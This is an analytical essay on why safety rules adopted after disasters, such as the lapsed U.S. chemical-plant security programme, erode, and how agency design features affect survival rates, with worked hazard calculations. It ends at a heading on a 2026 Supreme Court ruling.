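# Institutional design features that make post-disaster rules last

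## Why rules made after a disaster come undone

Governments and industries often adopt safety rules in the months after a disaster, and many of those rules later lapse, run out of money or go unenforced. A recent American example is the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) traces to the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required plants with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to follow approved security plans and check their staff against the federal terrorist watchlist. The law behind the programme was due to expire in July 2023, and that month the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it by two years. One senator blocked quick passage in the Senate the next day. The programme expired on 28 July (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023)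 and has not been revived. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Chemical Security* (September 2026) that high-risk plants were still handling their own security, without access to the watchlist.

The programme came undone without anyone having to win an argument against it. People who make and study policy tend to concentrate on getting a law passed. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) observe that when policy analysts consider politics at all, they usually ask whether a proposal can get enough votes and rarely whether it will gain supporters afterwards. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik had already followed six American reforms after enactment, and most of them eroded.

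### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of why attention fades is a 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. Downs divided public interest in a domestic problem into five stages. In the first, the problem exists, often at its worst, but only specialists worry about it. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become confident that government can fix the problem quickly. In the third, they learn how expensive a fix would be and that it would disrupt arrangements many of them benefit from. In the fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart, some feel threatened and others get bored, and by then another problem has usually begun to alarm the public. In the fifth, interest stays low for a long time, with occasional revivals.

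Legislators write safety rules while the public is alarmed, but the costs of following them continue after public interest fades. A chemical company pays for guards, vetting and paperwork every year and knows roughly how much it spends. The benefit is spread among the people nearby, each of whom becomes slightly less likely to suffer an already unlikely harm. GAO counted 89 million people living or working near a high-risk plant in 2025. The company therefore has a reason to employ a lobbyist, while no individual neighbour does. Downs added that interest drops once a problem stops supplying gripping pictures, as it did when the American city riots of the 1960s ended. A safety rule that works prevents such pictures, so its success can reduce interest in the problem it addresses.

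Hostile industry lobbying is a common reason for rules to fall, but the chemical rules expired even though business wanted them kept. The Chamber of Commerce was still urging the Senate to renew them two months later.

Downs worked from his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea by coding 2,071 changes in the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, covering every organisation they could find that was created, replaced or abolished. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, during or just after the height of public concern, which fits Downs's account. But in the areas where they could compare the two periods, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. They argue that an agency created by a surge of interest does not automatically disappear when the interest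 fades.

Downs wrote that bodies created at the peak of public attention "almost always persist", and gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was founded for the War on Poverty and still existed in 1972. Later counts suggest that agencies close more often than he thought. On one estimate, close to 60 per cent of US agencies created since 1946 had closed by the end of the century. Downs also conceded that, although the office had survived, its programmes had far less money than they needed to reduce poverty decisively.

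### Why a government cannot bind its successors

By the time interest has faded, the people in office are often new ones who did not make the original promises and may gain by dropping them. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that a new officeholder often regards undoing a predecessor's work as the best proof of his own ability.

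American constitutional doctrine forbids the direct remedy, a law that no later legislature could repeal. Posner and Vermeule (2002) dispute this doctrine in *Legislative Entrenchment*, but acknowledge that the Supreme Court treats it as an axiom that one legislature may not limit the next one's power to legislate on the same subject. Levinson and Sachs describe a similar consensus among scholars, who regard unrepealable statutes as plainly undemocratic, but point out that politicians have other ways to entrench what they want.

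A government may want to promise that a rule will stay, and everyone concerned may be better off if they could believe it, but they can't because a later government will be free to break the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The doubt does harm even before a rule is repealed. Lewis (2004) notes in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that interest groups discount a policy by how long they expect it to last. By the same reasoning, a company that expects a safety rule to vanish after the next election has little reason to rebuild a plant around it.

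Politicians can insulate a public body by giving it legal features that make it harder for a later government to direct, defund or abolish it. Typical features are fixed terms for the body's heads, a cap on how many commissioners may belong to one party, exemption from the president's budget review, and a statute so detailed that it leaves little room for reinterpretation. There are two main theories of why politicians do this.

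McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989) argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that insulating an agency from political pressure makes a bargain credible. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president all prefer a new safety regime to the status quo. Each knows that the others will later press the agency to move policy their way, and that the president, who appoints its leaders, is best placed to do so. Since they have little reason to trust a bare promise of restraint, the deal may collapse even though all three want it. Detailed duties and fixed procedures allow the deal to go through by removing the means of breaking that promise.

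Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the danger comes from the next election. A group that wins power can build whatever agency it likes, but "it does not own what it creates", in a line that de Figueiredo quotes. The next winners will have the legal right to wreck the agency, so the group uses its time in power to try to put it beyond their control. Harry Truman, then a senator, reasoned similarly in 1938 when he said that "transportation should be no political football" and argued for putting the regulation of waterways under an independent commission rather than a cabinet department.

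Drafters fear their partners in the first theory and their opponents in Moe's. After a disaster both fears are probably present, because the coalition is unusually broad and nobody expects it to hold. De Figueiredo argues from game theory that the incentive to insulate programmes depends on the electoral odds. When one side is fairly sure of keeping power, only the side that expects to lose insulates its programmes. Moe acknowledges that rigid procedures restrain an agency's friends as well as its enemies, and often produce an organisation that nobody would have designed on technical grounds.

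### Veto points and their limits

Lewis raises an objection to both theories. Insulation is created by legislation, so if an election brings in a majority that dislikes the agency, that majority can repeal the fixed terms and detailed procedures along with everything else. Yet the prospect of such an election is the reason the agency needed insulation.

Moe's answer rests on veto points, the stages in law-making at which one person or body can stop a change. An American bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and in the Senate it often needs more than a simple majority. The same obstacles that made the original law hard to pass will make it hard to reverse. This answer is much weaker for a British-style parliamentary system, where a government with a majority can usually pass what it likes. Politicians there have to protect a policy by other means. Lewis, citing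 Moe and Michael Caldwell, lists delivering the benefits early, spreading them widely, and organising the people who receive them so that repeal would be politically painful.

Even in the United States, veto points only partly protect agencies. Lewis cites research in which electoral turnover greatly increased the rate at which agencies closed, which should not happen if veto points made closing an agency as hard as Moe supposed. Lewis instead explains the longer life of insulated agencies by the fact that Congress decides whether an agency survives, and an agency the president cannot steer is more likely to keep producing policies Congress can accept. If he is right, fixed terms and similar protections would do little for an agency that Congress itself had turned against.

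Veto points protect the default, which is whatever happens if nobody passes a new law. A permanent statute continues by default, but a statute with an end date expires, so every veto point works against keeping it. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS and Congress* (2023) describes how this happened to the chemical-plant rules. With the recess approaching, supporters asked the Senate to renew the programme by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection defeats. Senator Rand Paul objected. He complained, with some justice, that the responsible committee had held no hearings on the programme, and he wanted to attach an unrelated proposal about checking new bills for duplication. The Senate could still have taken the slower route to a vote, but the programme was due to expire in a day or two.

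Much the same has been happening to a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks. Paul, who now chairs the committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks and utilities want the law extended to 2035. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap extends it only until 11 December 2026.

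Funding also lapses by default, since most agencies need a new appropriation every year. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast point out in *The Political Economy of Law* that a president can use the veto to hold spending down but not to get more than Congress wants to give. A supportive president therefore cannot rescue an agency that Congress has decided to underfund. An executive that opposes a programme can also weaken it without a new law, by having the agency slow its work or leave part of its budget unspent.

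### How rules end

Repeal, then, is only one danger among several. The main ways in which a rule can end are these:

- Repeal. Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in 1988 and, as Kamarck, in *Reinventing Reform*, recounts, repealed it almost immediately when better-off pensioners objected to paying for it.
- Lapse. The chemical-plant rules reached their end date and nobody renewed them in time.
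- Loss of money. Congress shut the Bureau of Mines, which it had founded in 1910 after a run of mining disasters, through the federal budget for 1996.
- Hollowing out, which means disabling a body that still exists by removing its leaders, staff, budget or will to enforce. The federal agency responsible for chemical security had 214 people on that work in fiscal year 2024 and 52 a year later, by GAO's count.
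- Drift, in which a rule keeps its wording but loses its effect because the world it regulates has changed. Kamarck traces the financial crisis of 2008 partly to new financial instruments that regulation had ignored.
- Exit by a party. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

Repeal and lapse leave a date in the record, but hollowing out and drift may not, so it helps to distinguish formal survival from durability. A rule or body formally survives if it still exists in law, whether or not it has staff, money or effect. Its durability is how long it keeps doing the job it was created to do. Patashnik uses the term "smothering" for one way a reform can survive formally without being durable, in which later policies destroy its spirit but leave it on the books. Kelman, who ran federal procurement policy in the 1990s and whose own reforms are among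 Patashnik's cases, finds hardly a sentence of the analysis to disagree with in *How to sustain reforms*.

Some protection can also outlast the rule or agency that provided it. When the chemical-plant rules lapsed, the fences and cameras did not disappear, and the Congressional Research Service expected some owners to keep them. It also noted that cameras are of little use without trained people watching them, and owners may now cut that expense. Checking names against the watchlist stopped altogether, because only the government can do it. Many agencies that close also have successors. Of the organisational changes that Peters and Hogwood recorded in commerce during the 1940s, 76 per cent were replacements of one body by another or by several. Counting agencies will therefore overstate both the protection lost when some close and the protection kept when others survive.

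### Five instruments

Designers of post-disaster rules have relied mainly on five instruments, often in combination. A standing agency is a permanent public body, with its own staff and legal powers, that writes or enforces the rules. A dedicated fund is money that the law sets aside for one purpose, usually raised through a particular tax, levy or fee. An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a law or power on a set day unless the legislature renews it. A review clause is milder, requiring a reassessment but leaving the law in force meanwhile. A treaty commits states to one another, so a government that abandons the rule breaks its word to other governments as well as its own voters. A self-regulatory body is an organisation that an industry sets up and pays for to set standards for its members and check that they meet them.

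Any of these can preserve a bad rule as easily as a good one. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* notes that an outdated law may need a major change, while entrenchment encourages only minor ones. The people who let a rule die are not always wrong about it. Paul told the Senate that the chemical-plant programme duplicated the work of other agencies, and a January 2021 GAO review had found some duplicate requirements in six of the eight other federal programmes it examined. The review also found possible gaps, where the law exempted certain plants altogether. Renewing the programme unchanged would have extended the overlaps and exemptions along with the protection. Kelman says that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the standing agency for American airline regulation, acted as an advocate for the old system, and that deregulation lasted partly because it eliminated the board.

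## How long laws, programmes and agencies usually last

To judge whether a standing agency or a dedicated fund makes a rule last, a designer needs to know how long rules usually last. A regulator that closes after 18 years looks like a failure if most agencies are permanent, but much less of one if nearly half close sooner. Researchers have published several such base rates since the 1970s, nearly all for the United States. They differ widely, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

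### Agencies

Scholars long believed that government agencies almost never closed, and their main evidence was Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman compared the agencies inside the US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 421 agencies in his data, only 27 (about 6 per cent) had ended.

Lewis (2002) explains in *The Politics of Agency Termination* why this method favoured survivors. An agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 existed on neither date, so Kaufman never counted it. Suppose Congress had founded 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1960. Kaufman would have counted 40 agencies and no closures. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, such as independent regulatory commissions, which earlier research had suggested were less secure. Many safety regulators are independent commissions.

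This error is called selection bias. Cases enter the sample partly because they lasted, which makes lasting look more common than it is. People make the same mistake informally. Lewis suggests that old agencies may seem more durable than new ones because we remember the old ones that still exist and have forgotten others, such as the Grain Futures Administration and the U.S. Shipping Board.

Lewis avoided the problem by following agencies from their founding. He used the federal government's official manual to list agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and some other types, and tracked each one until it closed or until the end of 1997. Of 426 agencies, 251 had closed. His article gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, dropped agencies that were meant to be temporary and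 some entries that did not belong, which left 227 closures among 398 agencies, or 57 per cent. Both counts are close to 60 per cent, but they understate how many of these agencies will eventually close, because an agency founded in 1995, for example, had only about two years to close before the data stopped.

It also overstates how much government activity stopped. Lewis counted an agency as closed if it and all its functions ended, but also if its name, location and functions changed while some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining duties. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings institutions, closed in 1989 because hundreds of them had failed, but its regulatory work went to two new bodies and a restructured deposit insurer. By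 contrast, the Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions, though it was too old to count towards the 60 per cent.

None of these counts measures hollowing out. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that budget cuts can leave an agency existing only in name, but they set such cases aside as rare and often a prelude to formal closure, without giving a count to support this. The 60 per cent therefore measures formal survival, and no comparable figure exists for durability.

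### From yearly rates to lifespans

An agency may run many programmes, and Congress can end or restructure one without ending the agency. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of Congress ending a given programme is 1 per cent a year, and the chance of Congress either ending or restructuring it is 4.5 per cent.

These percentages are hazard rates, meaning the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the rate stays constant at *h*, the share remaining after *t* years is (1 − *h*) to the power *t*. At 1 per cent a year, about 90 per cent remain after ten years (0.99¹⁰). At 4.5 per cent, about 63 per cent remain (0.955¹⁰). Out of 100 new programmes, then, about 63 would be unaltered after ten years, about 27 would still exist in a changed form, and about 10 would be gone.

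In this example, a designer who counted only abolitions would miss the 27 programmes that changed. Restructuring can help a rule, as when Congress fixes a defect or adds money. But it also reopens the original bargain and gives the rule's opponents another chance to shape it.

In the data that Carpenter and Lewis used, agencies closed at an average rate of 3.6 per cent a year. This hazard rate is the number of closures (227) divided by the number of agency-years (6,299), an agency-year being one agency observed for one year. Dividing the 57 per cent of agencies that closed by the 52 years the data span gives only about 1.1 per cent a year, which is far too low because the average agency was observed for only about 16 of those years.

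| Group | Event | Yearly hazard | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes in the example | Ended | 1% (assumed) | 90% | 74% |
| Federal agencies (Carpenter and Lewis) | Closed | 3.6% | 69% | 33% |
| Programmes in the example | Ended or restructured | 4.5% (assumed) | 63% | 25% |

The last two columns assume a constant hazard, and only the agency rate comes from data. They are useful mainly for showing how quickly small differences in the hazard add up. After 30 years, an annual hazard of 3.6 per cent leaves fewer than half as many survivors as one of 1 per cent.

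Survival studies often report a cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the yearly rates at which programmes change or end. It is not a probability and can rise well above one. At 4.5 per cent a year, it reaches 0.99 after 22 years, but about 36 in 100 programmes would be unaltered, because each year's rate applies only to the programmes that remain. The first year removes 4.5 out of 100, the second removes 4.5 per cent of the remaining 95.5, which is 4.3, and the losses go on shrinking. When the cumulative hazard equals *H*, the share surviving is roughly *e* to the power of −*H*, where *e* is about 2.718, so a cumulative hazard of one leaves about 37 per cent.

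### When the danger is greatest

In practice, the risk of termination changes with age. Anthony Downs argued that a bureau is most likely to die when it is new, and that the risk falls as it has more time to win supporters among the people it serves. Theories of insulation imply the opposite pattern, in which a new agency should be safest while the coalition that created it still holds power and become more exposed as that coalition breaks up.

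Carpenter and Lewis tested the two predictions and found that neither fits. An agency's risk of being terminated starts low, peaks when the agency is about five years old, and then generally declines. The timing of the peak is uncertain. In one of their models, the risks in the second and fifth years were not statistically distinguishable, and in others the risk was highest somewhere between five and twelve years. The lower risk in the first year, however, was statistically significant.

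Carpenter and Lewis explain the pattern by how politicians learn. A safety agency rarely makes the news unless something has gone wrong. Closing it is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they have seen enough failures to be confident that it is bad. Agencies that survive this period are more likely to be good, or at least to look good. A rival explanation is that coalitions take a few years to fall apart. The pattern remained when Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes of party control in their models, which counts against that explanation. They could not rule out another, that agencies become more expensive to run for a while.

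If this pattern holds, an agency founded after a disaster is in most danger a few years later, when the public alarm that led to its creation may well have faded, so surviving its first year is weak evidence that it will last.

Changes in party control also affect how long agencies and programmes last. Lewis found that an agency's hazard of termination was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The hazard more than tripled if one party held the House and the presidency when the agency was created and the other party later held both. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal programmes between 1971 and 2003 and found that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly affected how long they lasted.

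An agency may still last for years if its risk of closure triples. If the ordinary risk were 1 per cent a year, raising it to 3.4 per cent would reduce the chance of surviving ten years from 90 per cent to about 71 per cent. Lewis similarly estimates that the worst kind of turnover makes an agency about 20 per cent less likely to last ten years. A hostile government seldom stays in control for a decade, so the damage from a single one may be smaller.

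Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when budget deficits were high, even though politicians nearly always defend closures as a way to save money. They argue that closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay, relocation and new arrangements for work that the law still requires. However, a government short of money can leave a regulator open and cut its inspectors.

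### Major laws

Outright repeal of a major American law is rare. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) searched newspapers and historical reference works and found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 in each two-year Congress. Calculating a major law's chance of repeal in a given period would also require knowing how many such laws were in force.

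*Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), a research summary by Ragusa and Birkhead, describes spikes in repeals when a party returned to power after a long time in the minority and its members agreed with one another. For the Republicans who took both chambers in 1995, the model predicted that a one-standard-deviation increase in unity would raise the probability of repeal by 208 per cent. For a majority that had held both chambers throughout the previous decade, more unity made no difference. The laws repealed under the Republican majority included Glass–Steagall, which had separated commercial from investment banking in 1933, after a wave of bank failures. Its survival for more than 60 years did not protect it from a determined majority.

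Congress can also change a law without repealing it. In an earlier project, which he describes in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, Ragusa tracked repeals of individual provisions in landmark laws enacted from 1951 to 2006. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, used a stricter test, asking whether any later law had amended the original law. They found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. Durability depended on whether party control of government was divided and how far apart the House and Senate were ideologically when the law was enacted.

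This finding suggests that a lopsided vote after a disaster is not a reliable sign that a law will last. Legislators who agree that something must be done may agree on little else, and the compromises they write into the law make later changes more likely. The evidence is indirect, however, because Maltzman and Shipan measured divisions between institutions. A near-unanimous vote under unified government would not count as a diverse coalition by their measure. They also treated amendments that strengthened a law the same as any other change.

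Once a rule exists, political division helps it last. Lewis found that agencies were about twice as likely to close in a given year when one party held both the House and the presidency, and Ragusa and Birkhead found fewer repeals when the two chambers were further apart politically. A rule would therefore have the best chance of lasting if a unified government passed it and divided governments followed.

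### Whether the rule would have come anyway

A rule can last 50 years and still make little difference if the legislature would soon have adopted it anyway. Data on how long rules survive can't show whether this is the case, because they cover only rules that passed. A paper by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff also includes rules that failed, covering more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Persistence in policy*, 2023).

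He included only measures whose vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that wins 50.1 per cent is probably much like one that wins 49.9 per cent, since bad weather or a late advertisement could have changed either result. If narrow winners and narrow losers are alike on average, any large difference between them decades later must come from the result of the vote. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

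After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed. Supporters of the failed policies had won later, usually within the first few decades. Passing therefore made a difference of roughly 40 percentage points, about half of what one would estimate by following only the policies that passed. According to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a profile from Stanford's social science institute, IRISS, the gap was similar after 20 and 40 years and held across a wide range of topics.

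Freitas-Groff explains this persistence by a drop in interest, which tends to be unusually high when a policy reaches the ballot. Afterwards, few people care enough to reopen the question, whichever way it went. Fading attention therefore helps a rule last if it stays in force by default. He found little sign that policies lasted by creating their own supporters. Policies also persisted less if they had attracted more news coverage before the election season or directly affected more people.

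The figure of 80 per cent after a century can be consistent with the closure of nearly 60 per cent of agencies within about 50 years, because the two studies defined survival differently. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in place if some version of it was operative, while Lewis could count an agency as closed even when much of its work continued. A law can also remain in force when the bodies that administer it are closed or replaced.

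Disaster rules often pass by wide margins, and popular policies are more likely to pass eventually even if they fail at first. When Freitas-Groff simulated policies with more than 55 per cent support, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years. He also examined a smaller set of bills in Congress and found broadly similar persistence, except that bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form. A federal safety law that fails now may likewise pass in a weaker form some years later.

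### Applying the figures to post-disaster rules

No published study appears to directly compare how long laws passed after disasters last with how long other laws do. The closest evidence is Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that Congress often repeals wartime laws soon after the war ends. This is an imperfect guide because the end of a war removes the reason for the law, whereas a chemical plant remains dangerous long after people stop thinking about the last explosion. *Patterns of Lawmaking* (2017), a dissertation on 11,584 American laws, found that Congress passes laws faster during crises and that those laws are longer. Laws passed in haste might contain mistakes that need correcting, but their length might also leave less room for reinterpretation, so it is unclear whether being passed in a crisis makes a law more or less durable.

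The figures also apply less well to parliamentary systems, which have fewer veto points, and to treaties, which states leave for different reasons and at different rates. An expiry date concentrates a law's risk of ending on one day instead of spreading it over the years, so an average yearly risk would be nearly useless for judging a law like the one behind the chemical-plant programme.

A reasonable first guess for a permanent federal agency's chance of closing is 3.6 per cent a year, adjusted for how the agency was created. Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those created by executive action. One explanation is that only another statute can remove them. But Congress may also reserve statutes for the agencies it values most, which would have lasted longer anyway.

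The same doubt applies to every comparison of designs, including Lewis's later work on insulated agencies, because politicians do not give legal protections at random. Protection will look less effective than it is if they protect the agencies they expect opponents to attack, since those agencies started out in more danger, and more effective than it is if they protect the agencies that already have the most support. Freitas-Groff's study of close votes is the closest this literature has to a fair experiment, but those voters were deciding whether to have a policy at all, not whether to give it a board, a fund or an expiry date.

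## Setting up a standing agency

Whoever drafts the law for a new safety agency has to decide who creates it, who runs it, who can fire its leaders, which parties they may come from, who sees its budget request first, and whether it can give orders or only investigate. Lewis compared American agencies on most of these points in his 2004 article, which is probably still the most detailed evidence on them. His results need some adjusting because in June 2026 the Supreme Court largely ended the limits on firing commissioners that had made their fixed terms effective.

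Lewis examined whether agencies that Congress had shielded from the president lasted longer than others. His models cover 416 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 250 had closed by the end of 1997. As in his earlier count, he treated an agency as closed even if its work continued elsewhere, as with the four narcotics agencies replaced by a new drug enforcement agency.

### The main choices

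An agency can begin with a statute or with an order from the president or a department head. An order is quicker, which matters after a disaster, but an executive who can create an agency can often abolish it. Lewis estimated that a statute raises the chance of lasting 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and the chance of lasting 50 years by 20 to 30 points.

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) examines 63 bodies of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. The eight created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, while the others lasted 31.3 years. The difference was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the bodies' other features.

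Either a single administrator or a commission of several members can run the agency. Lewis found that agencies with a single head were about three times as likely as commissions to last 50 years, other things being equal. He points out that reports on government management have long criticised commissions as slow and unable to plan, which may make them easier targets. The usual argument for a commission is that a president has to win over more people to change its policy. In his view, a commission whose members the president can dismiss at will is hardly more independent than an ordinary bureau, and any real protection comes from the rules about who may sit on it and for how long.

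One such rule gives an agency's leaders fixed terms, usually of three to seven years. Lewis studied 59 agencies with fixed terms and put their chance of lasting 50 years at about 35 per cent, against 25 per cent for agencies without them. This is his weakest result, and he cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast that suggests why. They found that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board, whose members have fixed terms, in about two years on average by filling seats as they came open.

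Another rule is party balance, which commonly means that no more than three of five members may belong to the same party. Agencies with such a cap were more than twice as likely to last 50 years. But only 23 agencies had one, and 22 of them were commissions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the cap and how much from the kind of commission that gets one.

It matters who sees an agency's budget request first. Most agencies send theirs to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, which can change the figures before Congress sees them. OMB rules also forbid officials to volunteer opinions to Congress that conflict with the president's programme. Some agencies escape this review, or send their requests to Congress and OMB at the same time. Lewis put these agencies' chance of lasting 50 years at close to 60 per cent, compared with 20 per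 cent for other agencies.

Shielding an agency's budget from the president looks like the best option available, but Lewis's list of exempt agencies is mixed. Only seven had the exemption written into their own statutes. Most of the others were government corporations, such as Amtrak, or bodies belonging to Congress or the courts. Amtrak may have lasted more because of its passengers than because of its budget procedure. The list also includes the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. Its exemption could not protect it from Congress, which funded it and closed it in 1995.

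The last choice is between a regulator, which can issue binding rules and punish people who break them, and an investigator, which works out why an accident happened and recommends changes. Lewis estimated that a regulatory agency had a 48 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, and any other agency 25 per cent. He did not look at investigators separately. They may well do worse than regulators, since an industry can ignore their recommendations and a government can close them without having to reassign regulatory powers.

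### Working out the odds

The percentages above compare agencies that differ in one feature and are average in everything else. Lewis published enough of his model to calculate the combined effect of several features, which a designer wants to know.

His model predicts the logarithm of an agency's lifetime. It starts from a constant of 2.26 and adds a number, called a coefficient, for each feature the agency has. If the total is *u*, the chance of lasting *t* years is

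S(*t*) = 1 − Φ((ln *t* − *u*) / 1.39)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and 1.39 measures how widely lifetimes scatter around the prediction. Because the model uses logarithms, a coefficient of *c* multiplies the median lifetime by *e* to the power *c*.

| Feature | Coefficient | Median lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | +0.49 | 1.6 |
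| Fixed terms | +0.43 | 1.5 |
| Party balance | +1.16 | 3.2 |
| Exempt from normal OMB review | +1.41 | 4.1 |
| Regulatory powers | +0.94 | 2.6 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| Meant to be temporary | −1.50 | 0.2 |

For 50 years, ln *t* is 3.91. An agency with none of these features has a *u* of 2.26, so *z* is (3.91 − 2.26) / 1.39, or 1.19. About 88 per cent of the bell curve lies below that point, so the agency has about a 12 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

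Suppose Congress creates a commission by statute and gives its members fixed terms and a party cap. Then *u* is 2.26 + 0.49 − 0.69 + 0.43 + 1.16, or 3.65. That makes *z* 0.19, and the chance of lasting 50 years rises to about 43 per cent. Letting the commission bypass OMB adds 1.41, which raises *u* to 5.06 and the chance to about 80 per cent.

| Design (no regulatory powers) | *u* | Chance of lasting 50 years |
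|---|---|---|
| Commission with no protections | 1.57 | 5% |
| Single head with no protections | 2.26 | 12% |
| Statutory commission with fixed terms | 2.49 | 15% |
| Single head, created by statute | 2.75 | 20% |
| Statutory commission with fixed terms and party balance | 3.65 | 43% |
| The same, exempt from OMB review | 5.06 | 80% |

The table suggests that setting up an independent commission without the protections is worse than doing nothing. Such a commission has less than half the chance that a single-headed agency without protections has. A statute and fixed terms barely offset the disadvantage of the commission form, and most of the gain comes from the party cap and the budget exemption.

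These numbers are less exact than they look, and the ranking of the designs is more believable than the size of the gaps between them. The data span 52 years, so only agencies from the late 1940s could have reached the age of 50, and the rest of the estimate depends on the shape of the curve Lewis chose. The median lifetime at a *u* of 5.06 would be 158 years, which nobody has observed. Few agencies had the full set of features. The standard error for party balance is also large, so the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 9.

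Lewis's second model followed agencies year by year and allowed for changes in politics. In this model, the arrival of a new party in the White House raised an agency's hazard rate by 65 per cent, much as in his 2002 study, while an exemption from OMB review lowered the rate by about 70 per cent. An exempt agency under a hostile president would thus face roughly half the risk of a non-exempt agency under a friendly one (0.30 × 1.65 ≈ 0.5).

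### Whether the design did the work

Many agencies have several protections at once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of each one statistically. Lewis acknowledges this and notes that the overlap makes each estimate less precise, so any effect is harder to detect. As a check, he combined the features into a single index of insulation and found that more insulated agencies still lasted longer. This is evidence for insulation in general, but it doesn't show which feature a designer should prioritize if Congress will grant only one.

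The more serious doubt is that Congress may simply protect the agencies that already have strong backing. Lewis controlled for whether an agency regulated, judged disputes or sold services, because each kind of work attracts different interest groups. He also controlled for divided government when the agency was created and, in other versions of the analysis, for the size of the majority, how long it had held power and the year the agency began. None of these changed his conclusions. But he says the ideal measure would have been an agency's support among the people it served, which he did not have. That support is the factor most likely to produce both a strong statute and a long life, so the true effect of design is probably somewhat smaller than his estimates.

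On the other side, he argues that if fixed terms and party caps lengthen an agency's life, they must do so by changing how it behaves. A statute could prolong an agency's life just by making it harder to close, but a bill to abolish an agency needs the same votes with or without fixed terms and party caps. A change in behavior would fit his view that insulated agencies last because Congress can accept their policies. He had no measure of those policies, so he assumed this link and could not test it.

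The New Deal bodies make a useful second test because one president and one party's Congress created them all during the same crisis, so political differences at their creation explain less of how long they lasted. Only 16 of the 63 were left by 2007. Boin and colleagues found that being led by a commission raised a body's risk of closure at first but lowered it after about six and a half years. They estimated that a commission's risk was nearly nine times that of a single-headed body in the second year and less than half of it in the tenth. Independence from any larger organisation also raised the risk at first, then lowered it after about five and a half years.

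Those ratios are rough because they rest on only 63 cases, but the timing is a problem for anyone setting up an agency after a disaster. Carpenter and Lewis put the greatest risk of closure for American agencies at around the fifth year, when a commission may not yet have begun to benefit from its form. Democrats created the New Deal agencies and also controlled both Congress and the presidency when 83 per cent of the closures happened, so the risk did not come mainly from the opposing party.

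Boin and his co-authors concluded that no combination of features guarantees survival and that designers should aim for an agency that can adapt. Boin later tested that advice with another group in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016), which followed 142 independent federal agencies from 1933 to 2011 and recorded every change in the official statement of each agency's mission. Changing the mission had no clear effect overall, but timing seemed to matter a great deal. Agencies that changed their mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting them had more than seven times the usual hazard of closure, while those that changed it two years after such a law had about an eighth of it.

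Their explanation is that an agency that changes without being asked attracts attention and looks as if it has a problem. But the agency may already have been in trouble, which would make it likely both to rewrite its mission and to face legislation from Congress soon afterwards. Either way, the finding counts against giving a new agency a vague mandate and hoping it will reinvent itself when the technology changes. It may be safer for Congress to revisit the mandate on a schedule, so that the agency has instructions to respond to.

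Boin and colleagues also found that agencies in the bottom quarter by budget were about three times as likely to close as larger ones, and that a weak legal origin raised the risk of closure. Having a commission or board had no statistically significant effect on that risk in this group.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

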